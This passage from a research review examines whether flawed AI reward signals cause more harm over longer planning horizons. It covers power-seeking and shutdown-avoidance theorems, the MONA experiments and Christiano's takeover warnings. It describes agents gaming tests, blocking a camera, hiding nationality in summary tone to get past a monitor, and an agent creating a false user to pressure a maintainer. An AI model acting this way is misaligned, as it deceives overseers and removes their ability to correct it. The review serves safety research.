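
If the danger lies in unfamiliar situations, developers can reduce it by keeping the agent's choices close to those of the staff. They often do this by penalising differences between the agent's actions and the staff's at each step, but this penalty offers less protection as runs get longer.

Zhu and colleagues show why, using the same arithmetic as for copying errors. Suppose that in every state the agent's choice differs from the staff's with probability at most d, and that the proxy is exactly right on the staff's path and wrong by at most E per step elsewhere. Over T steps, the proxy's total for the agent can then be off by up to about EdT²/2. With E = 2 and d = 0.001, that is about 10 points after 100 steps and about 1,000 points after 1,000 steps. Beyond 1,000 steps, this limit grows only in proportion to T.

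Harm from a wrong goal can grow quadratically when the goal is wrong from the start but the agent only gradually reaches the situations where that matters. The figures are worst cases, but an agent that maximises the proxy has a reason to seek out those cases.

Laidlaw and colleagues found an example in a simulator of diabetes treatment, where the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. At each step, the trained policy acted much like the base policy, tending to give only slightly less insulin, but over time the simulated patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The researchers also proved that, in general, almost all penalties on differences in action fail to guarantee that the true reward won't fall.

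They recommend comparing how often the two policies visit each situation. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the base policy's behaviour, and measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the agent's visits differ from the base policy's. It is large when the agent spends much of its time where the base policy spends very little.

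To see how this depends on the length of a run, imagine an office whose tickets vary in value, so that the two scores correlate at 0.9 over the staff's work. Staff have a closing rule active for one step in a thousand. An agent that needs 20 steps to build the rule has it active for 13% of a 23-step run and 80% of a 100-step run. The square-root term is at least 1.8 for the shorter run and at least 11 for the longer one. In the longer run, the proxy score would have to rise by more than 11 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any true improvement. If the staff never use such a rule, the theorem doesn't apply.

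### Longer planning with an unreliable model

The ticket agent knows exactly what its rule will do, but real agents have to estimate the effects of their actions. Well-known research shows that an agent with unreliable estimates can get better results, even over the long run, by planning less far ahead.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish the discount factor that defines success, γ_eval, from the one the agent uses in planning, γ. They fix the rewards, let the effects of actions vary in every possible way, and ask which policies could be optimal. At γ = 0, when the agent cares only about the next reward, only one policy can be optimal (unless there are ties). Any policy that can be optimal at one value of γ can also be optimal at every higher value. In a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, the number of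 policies that can be optimal grows from 1 to at least 256, out of 1,024 possible policies, as γ increases.

A larger set gives more policies a chance to look best because of a quirk in the data. Statisticians call this overfitting. Jiang and colleagues turn it into a limit on the true reward lost, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ and has two terms:

- **The cost of short-sightedness**, R_max · (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)). This falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval.
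- **The cost of model error**, (2R_max / (1 − γ)²) · √(log(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n). This rises with γ.

R_max is the largest reward for one step, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal, and n is the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each state. The factor 2/(1 − γ)² rises from 2 at γ = 0 to 200 at γ = 0.9 and 20,000 at γ = 0.99. With little data, the limit can therefore be lowest at a planning horizon shorter than the true one.

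To test this, the researchers generated 1,000 random decision problems with 10 states and 2 actions, and set γ_eval to 0.99. For each problem, they produced data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs in which an agent acted at random. They estimated a model from each data set, found the best policy for that model at various values of γ, and scored it in the true problem. As γ increased and planning lengthened, the loss fell and then rose. The best γ was on average well below 0.99 for every amount of data, and it increased with more data. When performance was measured on the estimated model instead, it only improved with longer planning, so the agent's own calculations would not have revealed the loss from planning too far ahead.

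Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced the U-shape. They also calculated that the theoretical limit is U-shaped only between roughly 50,000 and 900,000 samples. The experiments used far less data, so the theory explains why an intermediate horizon can be best but doesn't predict which one.

### Does this apply to a wrong goal?

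These errors come from limited data, and they shrink as the agent gathers more. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) shows that good prior knowledge about the environment also reduces them, which makes longer planning worthwhile. But more data doesn't correct a wrong goal. More data about the ticket system would only make the agent surer that its rule will work.

Jiang and colleagues' counting argument also fails when the reward can be wrong. They note that if the reward could vary too, every policy could be optimal at every γ. A flawed reward can therefore make even the most short-sighted agent do anything. Short planning protects only against flaws that take time to exploit. If the proxy immediately gives 1 point for closing any ticket, an agent that looks one step ahead will close tickets unread from the start.

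Xu and colleagues come closer to studying a wrong goal, because their agents infer the reward from too few demonstrations. In four simulated tasks with a true discount factor of 0.99, two algorithms matched the expert best when they used a lower discount factor. The researchers argue that this happens because longer horizons allow more policies. However, they count policies while letting the reward vary, which is the case Jiang and colleagues excluded.

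Another of their theorems doesn't need that count. If the inferred reward is wrong by at most ε, and γ₀ is the true discount factor, the agent loses at most

2ε/(1 − γ) + R_max · (γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ))

A little algebra turns this into

R_max/(1 − γ₀) − (R_max − 2ε)/(1 − γ)

As long as ε is less than half of R_max, the value of this formula falls as γ rises towards γ₀. If the error is small everywhere and doesn't depend on the horizon, the formula gives no reason to plan over a shorter horizon than the task requires. For the ticket agent, ε is as large as the whole range of the true reward, and the formula's value is lowest at the shortest horizon. The argument for short planning therefore depends on the error being large somewhere or growing with the horizon.

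Systematic errors can also make a shorter planning horizon work better. Petrik and Scherrer, in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, trained a program to play Tetris, where a line counts the same whenever the player clears it, so the natural discount factor is 1. The program cleared about 4,000 lines per game with that factor and more than 20,000 with a factor between 0.84 and 0.88. The errors came from a simplified formula for the value of a position, not from a shortage of data. Petrik and Scherrer suggest that the lower factor helped because rewards in Tetris are sparse while errors in the formula arise at every step, so discounting removed more error than reward. Because the score itself was correct, this is still evidence about errors in pursuing a correct goal.

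### What limits the damage

Limiting how far ahead an agent plans can also prevent useful work. Suppose the ticket agent could spend 20 steps fixing the software fault behind many complaints, after which each honest step would earn 0.5 on both scores. Ignoring the closing rule, the repair is worthwhile from T = 26. An agent that plans only 22 steps ahead avoids the harmful closing rule but never fixes the fault, and over 200 steps it forgoes 70 points of true reward. No planning limit in this example prevents the rule while allowing the repair, because the rule becomes attractive at a shorter horizon than the repair does.

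Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, show that planning over a short horizon sacrifices little performance when actions barely affect later situations. This is true of a recommender system if today's recommendation doesn't affect the outcome of tomorrow's. But such an agent can't set up a long exploit either, so short planning sacrifices the least performance where the danger of long exploits is smallest.

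Longer planning can add only a limited amount of harm. In any problem with finitely many states and actions, the optimal policy stops changing once the discount factor passes a threshold called the Blackwell discount factor. The ticket agent reaches this point when it first builds the rule. Planning further ahead than that doesn't make its policy worse, and the harm then depends on how long the agent runs.

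Some proxies are wrong but harmless. If a proxy adds the same bonus to every step, it misjudges every total by the same amount and leaves the agent's choices unchanged. Karwowski and colleagues measured the difference between two rewards as an angle, after removing differences that no policy can affect, and proved that the angle is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, it can hack every other proxy unless the proxy or the true reward is constant. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is always a useful proxy it can't hack. If the ticket agent can only work honestly or build the rule, its proxy ranks the two correctly in runs of up to 22 steps and wrongly in longer ones.

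A proxy reward that ranks some policies wrongly may still lead to a good policy. Karwowski and colleagues trained agents in small artificial environments on proxies that blended the true reward with an unrelated one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the agents optimised the proxy harder. They also report that short-sighted agents were less affected. The 19.3% figure depends on how they built the proxies, so it doesn't estimate how often proxies fail in practice.

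Finally, errors mostly cancel if each step's error is independent of the others and equally likely to be positive or negative. The total misjudgement is then typically about ε√T, far below Tε. With ε = 0.1 and 10,000 steps, that is about 10 points instead of 1,000. But an agent that keeps returning to the same situation meets the same error every time, so those errors add up. An agent that compares many policies also tends to choose one whose errors raise its score, and the rule that closes tickets unread looks best to the agent because all of the rule's errors are in its favour.

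## Arguments that long horizons turn small goal errors into catastrophes

A manager who finds the ticket agent's closing rule can delete it, and the agent will go back to working honestly. Arguments for catastrophe try to show that an agent with a slightly wrong goal and plenty of time would do far more harm, either by using up something its goal leaves out or by stopping people from correcting the agent.

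### Leaving out something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a goal that is right as far as it goes but incomplete. Their argument has five premises:

1. People value L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better.
2. The attributes share limited resources, so past some point the agent can increase one only by reducing another.
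3. The agent's proxy counts fewer than L attributes.
4. The agent keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.
5. At least one omitted attribute can fall a long way before it reaches a floor.

The conclusion is that the true value of the world eventually falls below any given level, provided its minimum possible value is low enough.

One example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and none of the four can fall below zero.

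| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| No spare attention left | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best state | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting value | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system uses spare attention, without any loss. It then takes attention from diversity and well-being, which is also worthwhile until all four reach 5. The proxy keeps rising past that point, so the agent can't tell from its own score when to stop.

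The floor at zero keeps the loss modest here. An unlimited loss requires that an omitted attribute can fall without limit and that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every u, the set of possible states worth at least u must be compact.) Diminishing returns usually ensure the second condition. Without them, the loss may not be unlimited. If each added unit of revenue always reduced well-being by one unit, and the two units were always worth the same, the agent could trade well-being for revenue forever without changing the total.

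The theorem applies even if the proxy omits only one attribute in a thousand. This is consistent with the 2Tε limit on harm, which assumes a reward that is nearly right in every state. Here the gap between proxy and true value widens as the omitted attribute falls, so no small ε covers every state. But the theorem describes only where the optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there, and the optimisation could take place within a single long run or over years of retraining.

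Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the agent can avoid the loss by leaving every omitted attribute exactly as it found it, since any gain in the proxy is then a true gain. This is difficult because designers would have to protect attributes they never thought to list.

Their alternative is to have a person look at the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the agent a new proxy or switch it off. An agent could still wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first check. Checks are guaranteed to help only if the agent is efficient, meaning it never wastes what it takes from an omitted attribute, and changes the world slowly compared with the time between checks. For each new proxy, the person picks the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource. In the table, those are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, when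 the person should stop the agent. If the agent also leaves omitted attributes alone between checks, the process converges to the best possible state.

All of this depends on the agent leaving people free to change its proxy.

### Resources and shutdown

Many AI safety researchers doubt that a far-sighted agent would leave people free, because money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal. An agent that plans far enough ahead will account for this, so agents with very different goals should all tend to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

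Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Then they take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Suppose turning right leads to a copy of everything available on the left, plus something extra. For each assignment that makes left better, swapping the matching rewards gives an assignment that makes right better, so right is better at least as often as left.

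The discount factor γ determines how much the extra options count. Suppose shutdown pays x per step forever, while carrying on pays y at the next step and then lets the agent settle in whichever of N other states pays most, at z per step. The agent prefers shutdown when

x > (1 − γ)y + γz

At γ = 0, only y matters, and shutdown is optimal half the time if rewards are assigned at random. As γ approaches 1, shutdown is optimal only if its reward exceeds that of every one of the N alternatives, which happens in one of N + 1 cases. The probability is 10% with nine alternatives and 0.1% with 999.

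Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximise their average reward over an endless run (γ = 1). For most reward functions, the best policy avoids ending in any given final state, such as shutdown. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" screen while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes open, so staying alive is best under most scoring rules, including ones quite unlike the game's own. They also have a result for every γ, but it requires symmetries that few environments have. They conjecture that agents with γ near 1 would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

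These theorems are about optimal policies in worlds with finitely many states, all fully visible to the agent. Training seldom produces an optimal policy, and designers don't pick rewards at random. The researchers answer that the result doesn't require a random draw, because it covers the reassignments of any single reward function. But it gives every reassignment equal weight, and they acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards. A nearly correct goal is not typical of these reassignments. If the intended reward strongly favours accepting shutdown, a small error in the reward for every state would leave that preference intact.

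The incentive doesn't come from the goal error, since an agent with a perfectly specified goal would also have it if the agent earned more by running longer. The error changes how the agent uses its extra resources and time.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows more directly how a small error in rewarding a means can keep an agent from the intended goal. In its main example, reaching the goal earns a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy reward is correct except that it gives M/20 per step for being in an intermediate state that helps the agent reach the goal. An agent that maximises its long-run average proxy reward stays in that intermediate state forever and never reaches the goal.

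A short-sighted agent would not stay put. Suppose the goal is one step away and a second visit is too far off to matter. Staying put is worth (M/20)/(1 − γ), which exceeds M only when γ is above 0.95, meaning an effective horizon longer than 20 steps. The error is small compared with the largest reward, M, but large compared with the average reward per step that an agent can earn by pursuing the goal as intended, and a far-sighted agent compares averages.

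### A proposed ban on long-term planners

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, draw a policy conclusion from incentives of this kind. People can withhold reward from an agent built to maximise it, so the agent does better by removing their control if it gets the opportunity. They extend this argument from reinforcement learning to long-term planning agents in general. Planning matters because escaping control takes effort now and brings benefits later, much as the ticket agent's closing rule became worthwhile only in runs of 23 steps or more.

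Their other main premise is that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. A capable planner has no reason to attempt escape during a test that offers no real chance of it, and a test that does offer a real chance is itself dangerous. They conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should tightly control the resources needed to build them.

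The premise about testing has some support. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a November 2026 lecture in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. Concealing a long-term plan would require more than noticing a test.

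Deciding which systems the ban would cover is harder. An agent is a long-term planner if its optimisation horizon is long, regardless of how long it runs. Developers often train language model agents both to imitate human text and to earn rewards on individual tasks, so there may be no single optimisation horizon for a regulator to inspect.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) shares the worry about testing. It warns that agents might behave well until a set date, or misbehave only when their supervisors aren't paying attention. But it would have regulators look at how far an agent operates autonomously, which is closer to the length of its unsupervised runs and much easier to observe. This would leave more useful systems legal, but it would also rely more on human checks, which an agent that waits for inattentive supervisors would defeat.

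### Christiano's argument and forecast

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He has long described a slower route to disaster that needs no single agent with a long horizon:

1. AI systems become much better at pursuing what people can measure than what people actually want.
2. For a while, people notice the gaps and correct them with better measures and extra rules.
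3. As the systems grow more complex, people can no longer work out the corrections themselves. They delegate that job to AI as well, and judge the results by another measurable proxy, perhaps over a longer period.
4. Eventually so many systems are pursuing simple goals that together they resist any large-scale attempt to fix the problem.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the result to delegating work to 100 billion employees. By then people have no other way to get the work done, and the employees can stop anyone who tries to reverse the change.

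The horizon in this argument is how long a society has been delegating, even if every task is short. Harm accelerates because the error wears down people's ability to correct it. The third step is doubtful, because schools and companies have long used flawed measures and often revise them when the damage shows. Carmakers, for example, recall faulty models after a handful of accidents. The argument works only if people lose the ability to make corrections before the harm becomes obvious enough to make them act.

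At the Hinton Lectures (9–11 November 2026; AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*), Christiano gave a much more urgent warning. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Part of his reasoning is that training rewards the wrong goal, high scores rather than actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. His example was a Claude agent in a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete its assigned challenge, and when a human maintainer stood in the way, it created a false user to argue its case.

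According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and that people who wanted to stop them could not. He put the chance of this at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%. He was speaking as a private citizen, although he had recently joined OpenAI's board.

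These figures are an expert's judgement, and they depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says one reason for alarm is that AI systems may soon automate AI research and so speed up their own improvement. This would make agents more capable, and so make an existing goal error more dangerous regardless of how long the agent runs. The forecast therefore supports the claim that goal errors can become catastrophic, but it is little evidence that harm rises with the number of steps.

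### When a loss is permanent

Adding up the true reward lost at each step of a run can badly understate this kind of harm. Suppose an agent locks its managers out at step 990 of a 1,000-step run, and every later step loses 1 point. The loss measured over the run is 10 points. If nobody can regain access for another 100,000 steps, the total loss is about ten thousand times as large, and nearly all of it comes after the measured run ends.

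Recoverability captures only part of the problem, because it assumes that an expert can take over after a mistake. If the agent locks people out, nobody can take over, so that single step can commit them to every later loss. Because the effects of such a step last, people should fear it, and an agent with a discount factor γ near 1 may favor it.

Longer runs also give rare events more chances to occur. If each step carries a constant 1 in 10,000 chance of an irreversible mistake, the chance of at least one is about 10% over 1,000 steps and 63% over 10,000, which is slower than proportional growth. Average loss per step would not reveal this risk if it were measured only on runs without such a mistake.

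### Reasons to expect less harm

Frequent correction can greatly reduce harm when mistakes are reversible. Suppose the loss per step starts at zero and rises by a at each step. Over T steps, the total loss is about aT²/2. If a check every n steps resets the loss per step to zero, the total is only about aTn/2, which grows in proportion to T. Over 10,000 steps, checking every 100 steps prevents 99% of the loss. If the manager also finds and fixes the flaw in the goal, that flaw causes no further harm.

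Christiano objects that the checks may not work when they matter most. Besides the problem with tests, Gibbs reports his warning that "our brakes are not good enough" and that developers should slow down until they can reliably slow down later. Competition makes slowing down harder because each developer expects others to continue. These are reasons to doubt particular checks, but they don't show how well correction works for an agent whose actions people can inspect and undo.

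Goals learned from human data might also be wrong in harmless ways. A model trained on a lot of human writing may pick up at least a rough version of most things people value, in which case its goal would have the wrong weights but few complete omissions. In the recommender example, if the proxy counts all four attributes but gives diversity and well-being only 80% of their proper weight, the state that maximises the proxy has a true value of 19.9 out of 20. The true value is 19.0 if those two attributes get half their proper weight, and 14.1 if the proxy leaves them out. Once the proxy has reached its maximum, running the optimiser for longer doesn't make any of these results worse.

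That comfort depends on diminishing returns. If each extra unit of a resource is as useful to the agent as the last, a slightly wrong weight can send all of it to the wrong place. People also disagree about how human-like an AI's motivations must be for it to be safe, a question Carlsmith (2025) discusses in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*. And further training on scores may push a model away from what it learned from people. Field quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, saying that producing answers people like doesn't ensure that a system is pursuing the goals they intended.

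Finally, failures over long runs may be incoherent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an agent that fully maximizes its proxy, Turner and colleagues assume an optimal agent, and Cohen and colleagues consider very capable planners. But Hägele and colleagues found that as models took more actions, variation between attempts accounted for a larger share of their error. An agent with such inconsistent behavior would struggle to carry out a long exploit. If each step has a 5% chance of going wrong and one wrong step ruins the plan, a 20-step exploit succeeds 36% of the time and a 200-step exploit less than once in 25,000 attempts. However, the same unreliability would ruin a 200-step repair, so developers have good reason to remove it.

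## Reinforcement learning experiments with a deliberately wrong reward

Few published experiments with a deliberately wrong reward seem to test what happens as the horizon grows. The most direct test is in *MONA*, where Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) changed how far ahead an agent planned but kept its flawed reward the same.

### Blocking the camera

The test is a small game called Camera Dropbox, in which the agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The researchers want it to push exactly one box into the hole. A camera pointed along the bottom row towards the hole ends the game when it detects a box going in, but a box can block its view. The agent can therefore block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first.

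The proxy reward gives 1 for every box in the hole. The true reward gives 1 for the first box and deducts 1 for each additional box. Both deduct 0.01 per step, and a game lasts at most 50 steps. For illustration, if the intended solution takes 6 steps and the camera trick takes 15, the intended solution scores 0.94 on both rewards, while the trick scores 1.85 on the proxy and −0.15 on the true reward.

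The researchers used value iteration to compute the agent's best policy for planning horizons from one step up to the whole game. This method works backwards from the end of the planning period, so M rounds of calculation give an agent that looks M steps ahead. Because the calculation is exact, differences in behaviour come from the horizon and not from how well the agent has learned.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can rarely see a reward, because it gets none until a box drops. To guide it, the researchers added a second score, called approval, that measures how much each move improves the agent's prospects. They derived this score from a policy that plays the game as intended, then added random noise to imitate an overseer with imperfect foresight.

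As the horizon grew, the agent's behaviour went through up to three stages. At very short horizons, it could fail to get any box into the hole. At longer ones it pushed in a single box, as intended, and at even longer ones it blocked the camera. Accurate approval makes the intended behaviour possible even with a horizon of one step. Noisy approval makes failure more common at short horizons, so the agent has to look further ahead to succeed. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a horizon long enough for the agent to push in one box but too short for it to block the camera. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided blocking the camera better than an agent with very noisy approval did.

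In another version of the game, the boxes were semi-transparent and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the trick required, the further ahead the agent could plan without using it. Likewise, the threshold for the ticket agent's closing rule came later when the rule took longer to build. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that developers usually won't know how long the shortest exploit is.

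Past the threshold, the loss in the two-box game barely grows, because there are no more boxes to push. The 50-step limit also stayed the same. So the experiment shows that a goal error can become harmful when the optimisation horizon passes a certain length, but it doesn't measure how that harm changes over a longer task.

### Replacing foresight with approval

The method that gave the paper its name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses its action at step t to maximise

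r(sₜ, aₜ) + the expected total of all later rewards

A MONA agent maximises

r(sₜ, aₜ) + A(sₜ, aₜ)

where A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer gives this score without waiting to see what the action leads to.

The ticket agent's first step towards its closing rule is to ask for a permission it doesn't need for today's work. Ordinary training reinforces that request with the reward for all the tickets the agent later closes. Under MONA, the reward for the request depends only on the manager's judgment of it at the time. She can withhold credit without suspecting a plot, simply because she sees no use for the permission, and the agent then has no reason to learn the first step of the plan.

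Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current situation and scores, but not later situations or rewards. An agent under ordinary training has an incentive to influence all of them.

A simple planning limit that stopped the ticket agent from building its rule also stopped it from repairing the software fault behind many complaints. Under MONA, the agent could still learn to make the repair, because the manager overseeing it can understand why each step is worthwhile and approve it. The foresight comes from the manager, so the agent learns long plans only if they make sense to the manager.

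A neural network trained by trial and error showed the same difference in Camera Dropbox. On average over ten training runs of each kind, the ordinary agent learned to block the camera and the MONA agent learned to push in one box. When MONA training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned this behavior. MONA therefore did more in this test than keep the agent from discovering that it could block the camera.

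### Two-step tasks for language models

The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024. Each task had only two steps. Both training methods used the same scores and differed only in whether the reward from the second step could reinforce the first.

In the first task, the agent received a programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. A second model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The agent then wrote a program and was rewarded for how many of its own tests the program passed, with a small penalty for length. It could raise its score by writing correct tests that were far too easy. The researchers measured true performance with separate, high-quality tests that the agent never saw. They used about 650 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained ten times with each method.

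Ordinary training produced a higher measured score than MONA, but the resulting programs did worse on the hidden tests. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the agent answered a request to sort a list by writing the same test ten times, with a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. Later in training it wrote programs that returned a constant. The researchers had instructed the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which makes the starting point rather artificial.

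The second task was to decide on loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. In the first step, the agent summarised the application, and a monitor penalised any reference to nationality. In the second, it saw only the summary and accepted or rejected the loan. It earned +1 for matching the label in the data and −1 otherwise. The researchers had rigged the labels: in the training data, every Welsh applicant deserved acceptance and every English applicant rejection, while income and expenses predicted the label only 70% of the time. The best possible average without using nationality was therefore

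0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

Over five training runs with each method, the MONA agent scored about 0.4 and the ordinary agent scored higher. The monitor barely penalized either. The ordinary agent had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. When a teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 was described as Welsh, the agent praised a low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it warned of very little disposable income. This kind of change greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score and left the MONA agent's unchanged.

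An exploit spread over two steps can therefore get past a monitor that reads all of the first step. But both tasks compare a horizon of one step with a horizon of two, so we can't use them to estimate how fast harm grows beyond two steps.

### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA does not prevent exploits that fit into one step. For example, in the programming task, an agent could write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. The remedy is to make the steps small enough for an overseer to judge, which becomes harder as agents do more in each step. An agent could also mislead the overseer within a single step, or pursue long-term goals it acquired outside this training.

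MONA can also reduce performance. In a 2016 Go match, the program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who judged moves in advance would probably have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, and presented it as preparation for systems whose plans people can't follow.

The greatest practical difficulty is keeping approval independent of results. An overseer might reasonably want to see how a plan turns out before approving it, but if approval waits for the real outcome, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. In the loan task, the researchers instead let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used that outcome as the approval score. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen model, and the decisions again depended on nationality.

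In practice, overseers will often be trained models. Heath (2026) made a first attempt to test that case in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath first checked the original team's published data without repeating the training. In those data, the ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never blocked the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the ideal approval score with simple classifiers trained on examples of good and bad play. The best agent trained this way also never blocked the camera, but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games.

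That agent may have been safe only because it was incompetent, since Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work. Most of the results come from a single training run. The pilots covered horizons of only one and four steps, so they provide little evidence about how harm changes with the horizon.

An agent with a longer horizon may still fail to find an exploit. Farquhar and colleagues built an environment in which two language model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Agents that learned from the whole series could have profited by taking turns to win at very low prices. They tried this, and even hid signals in the size of their bids, but always went back to bidding competitively. The researchers suspect that the scheme was too hard to learn because the episodes were long and two agents were training at once.

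### More optimisation with the same reward

Many claims about reward hacking rest on an experiment that varied something other than task horizon. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave agents nine flawed rewards across four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. Some rewards weighted the right considerations incorrectly. Others measured the wrong thing, such as traffic speed instead of commuting time, or measured the right thing in too small an area.

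The researchers then made the agents more capable in four ways.

| What they increased | Where | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the neural network | All four environments | Usually rose | Fell for five of the nine proxies |
| Amount of training | Riverraid | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Precision of the agent's actions | Traffic | Stayed about the same | Fell |
| Quality of its information | Pandemic | No clear change | Fell slightly |

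In four of the five cases where larger networks did worse, the true reward fell suddenly as network size increased. One agent controlled a car joining a motorway, and its proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks merged the car, briefly slowing the traffic behind it. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the car on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, but average commuting time also rose because the stopped car never arrived. In most of the nine cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so a strong correlation did little to prevent these failures.

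These results are good evidence that a fixed goal error can do more harm when the agent is more capable. However, none of the four quantities is the task horizon. The "training steps" in such experiments measure how much practice an agent has had, not how long it runs once trained. Action precision is also easy to mistake for task horizon, because Pan and colleagues introduce it with the example of a car that corrects its course every millisecond instead of every second, which would mean many more steps. In the experiment, however, they varied how coarsely they rounded the car's acceleration.

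Optimising an agent more is different from running it for more steps. A ticket agent may discover the closing rule if the company trains it for another month. If the company instead runs an already trained agent for another month, the policy doesn't change, so an honest policy stays honest. The agent's behaviour may still drift during a run, but that is a separate effect. Pan and colleagues found that more optimisation can cause sudden harm, but their results don't show whether more steps can.

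A longer run can also involve more optimisation. An agent that repeatedly revises its work to raise a visible score is optimising while it runs, so every extra step gives it another chance to find an exploit. The evidence about more optimisation is therefore relevant to longer runs of such an agent.

### When to stop optimising

If more optimisation of a flawed proxy first helps and then hurts, developers could try to stop in between. Karwowski and colleagues, whose geometric account explains why the best policy can change suddenly, worked out when to do so. Their rule needs an estimate of how wrong the proxy might be, expressed as the largest possible angle θ between it and the true reward. Training should stop once

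gain in proxy reward / change in behaviour < sin(θ) · (size of the proxy reward)

Early in training, a small change in behaviour (how often the agent takes each action in each situation) brings a large gain in the proxy. The gains shrink as the agent uses up the easy improvements. Once they are small enough, the true reward could be falling, given the estimate. Developers should stop training when the rate of gain drops below 17% of the highest possible rate if the error is up to 10 degrees, or below 50% if it is up to 30 degrees.

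In the researchers' small artificial environments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward that further optimisation would have caused. But stopping early also gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule is designed for the worst case and most true rewards would have kept rising. The guarantee no longer holds if the real error is larger than the estimate, and a designer who has overlooked something will probably underestimate the error.

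Early stopping limits the search for exploits during training, but not how long the finished agent runs. An agent that learns an exploit before training stops can keep using it for as long as it runs.

### Changing the horizon and little else

Karwowski and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments that vary the discount factor γ under a wrong reward. They generated random environments with 8 to 64 states, drew γ uniformly between 0 and 1, and measured how far the true reward fell from its peak as the agent optimised the proxy reward harder. They scaled the true reward so that the worst policy scored 0 and the best scored 1.

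On the fitted line, the average fall grows from about 0.003 when γ is near 0 to about 0.010 when γ is near 1, which is about three times as large but still only 1% of the full range. Differences in γ explained about 0.5% of the variation between cases, compared with 8% for the angle between the two rewards.

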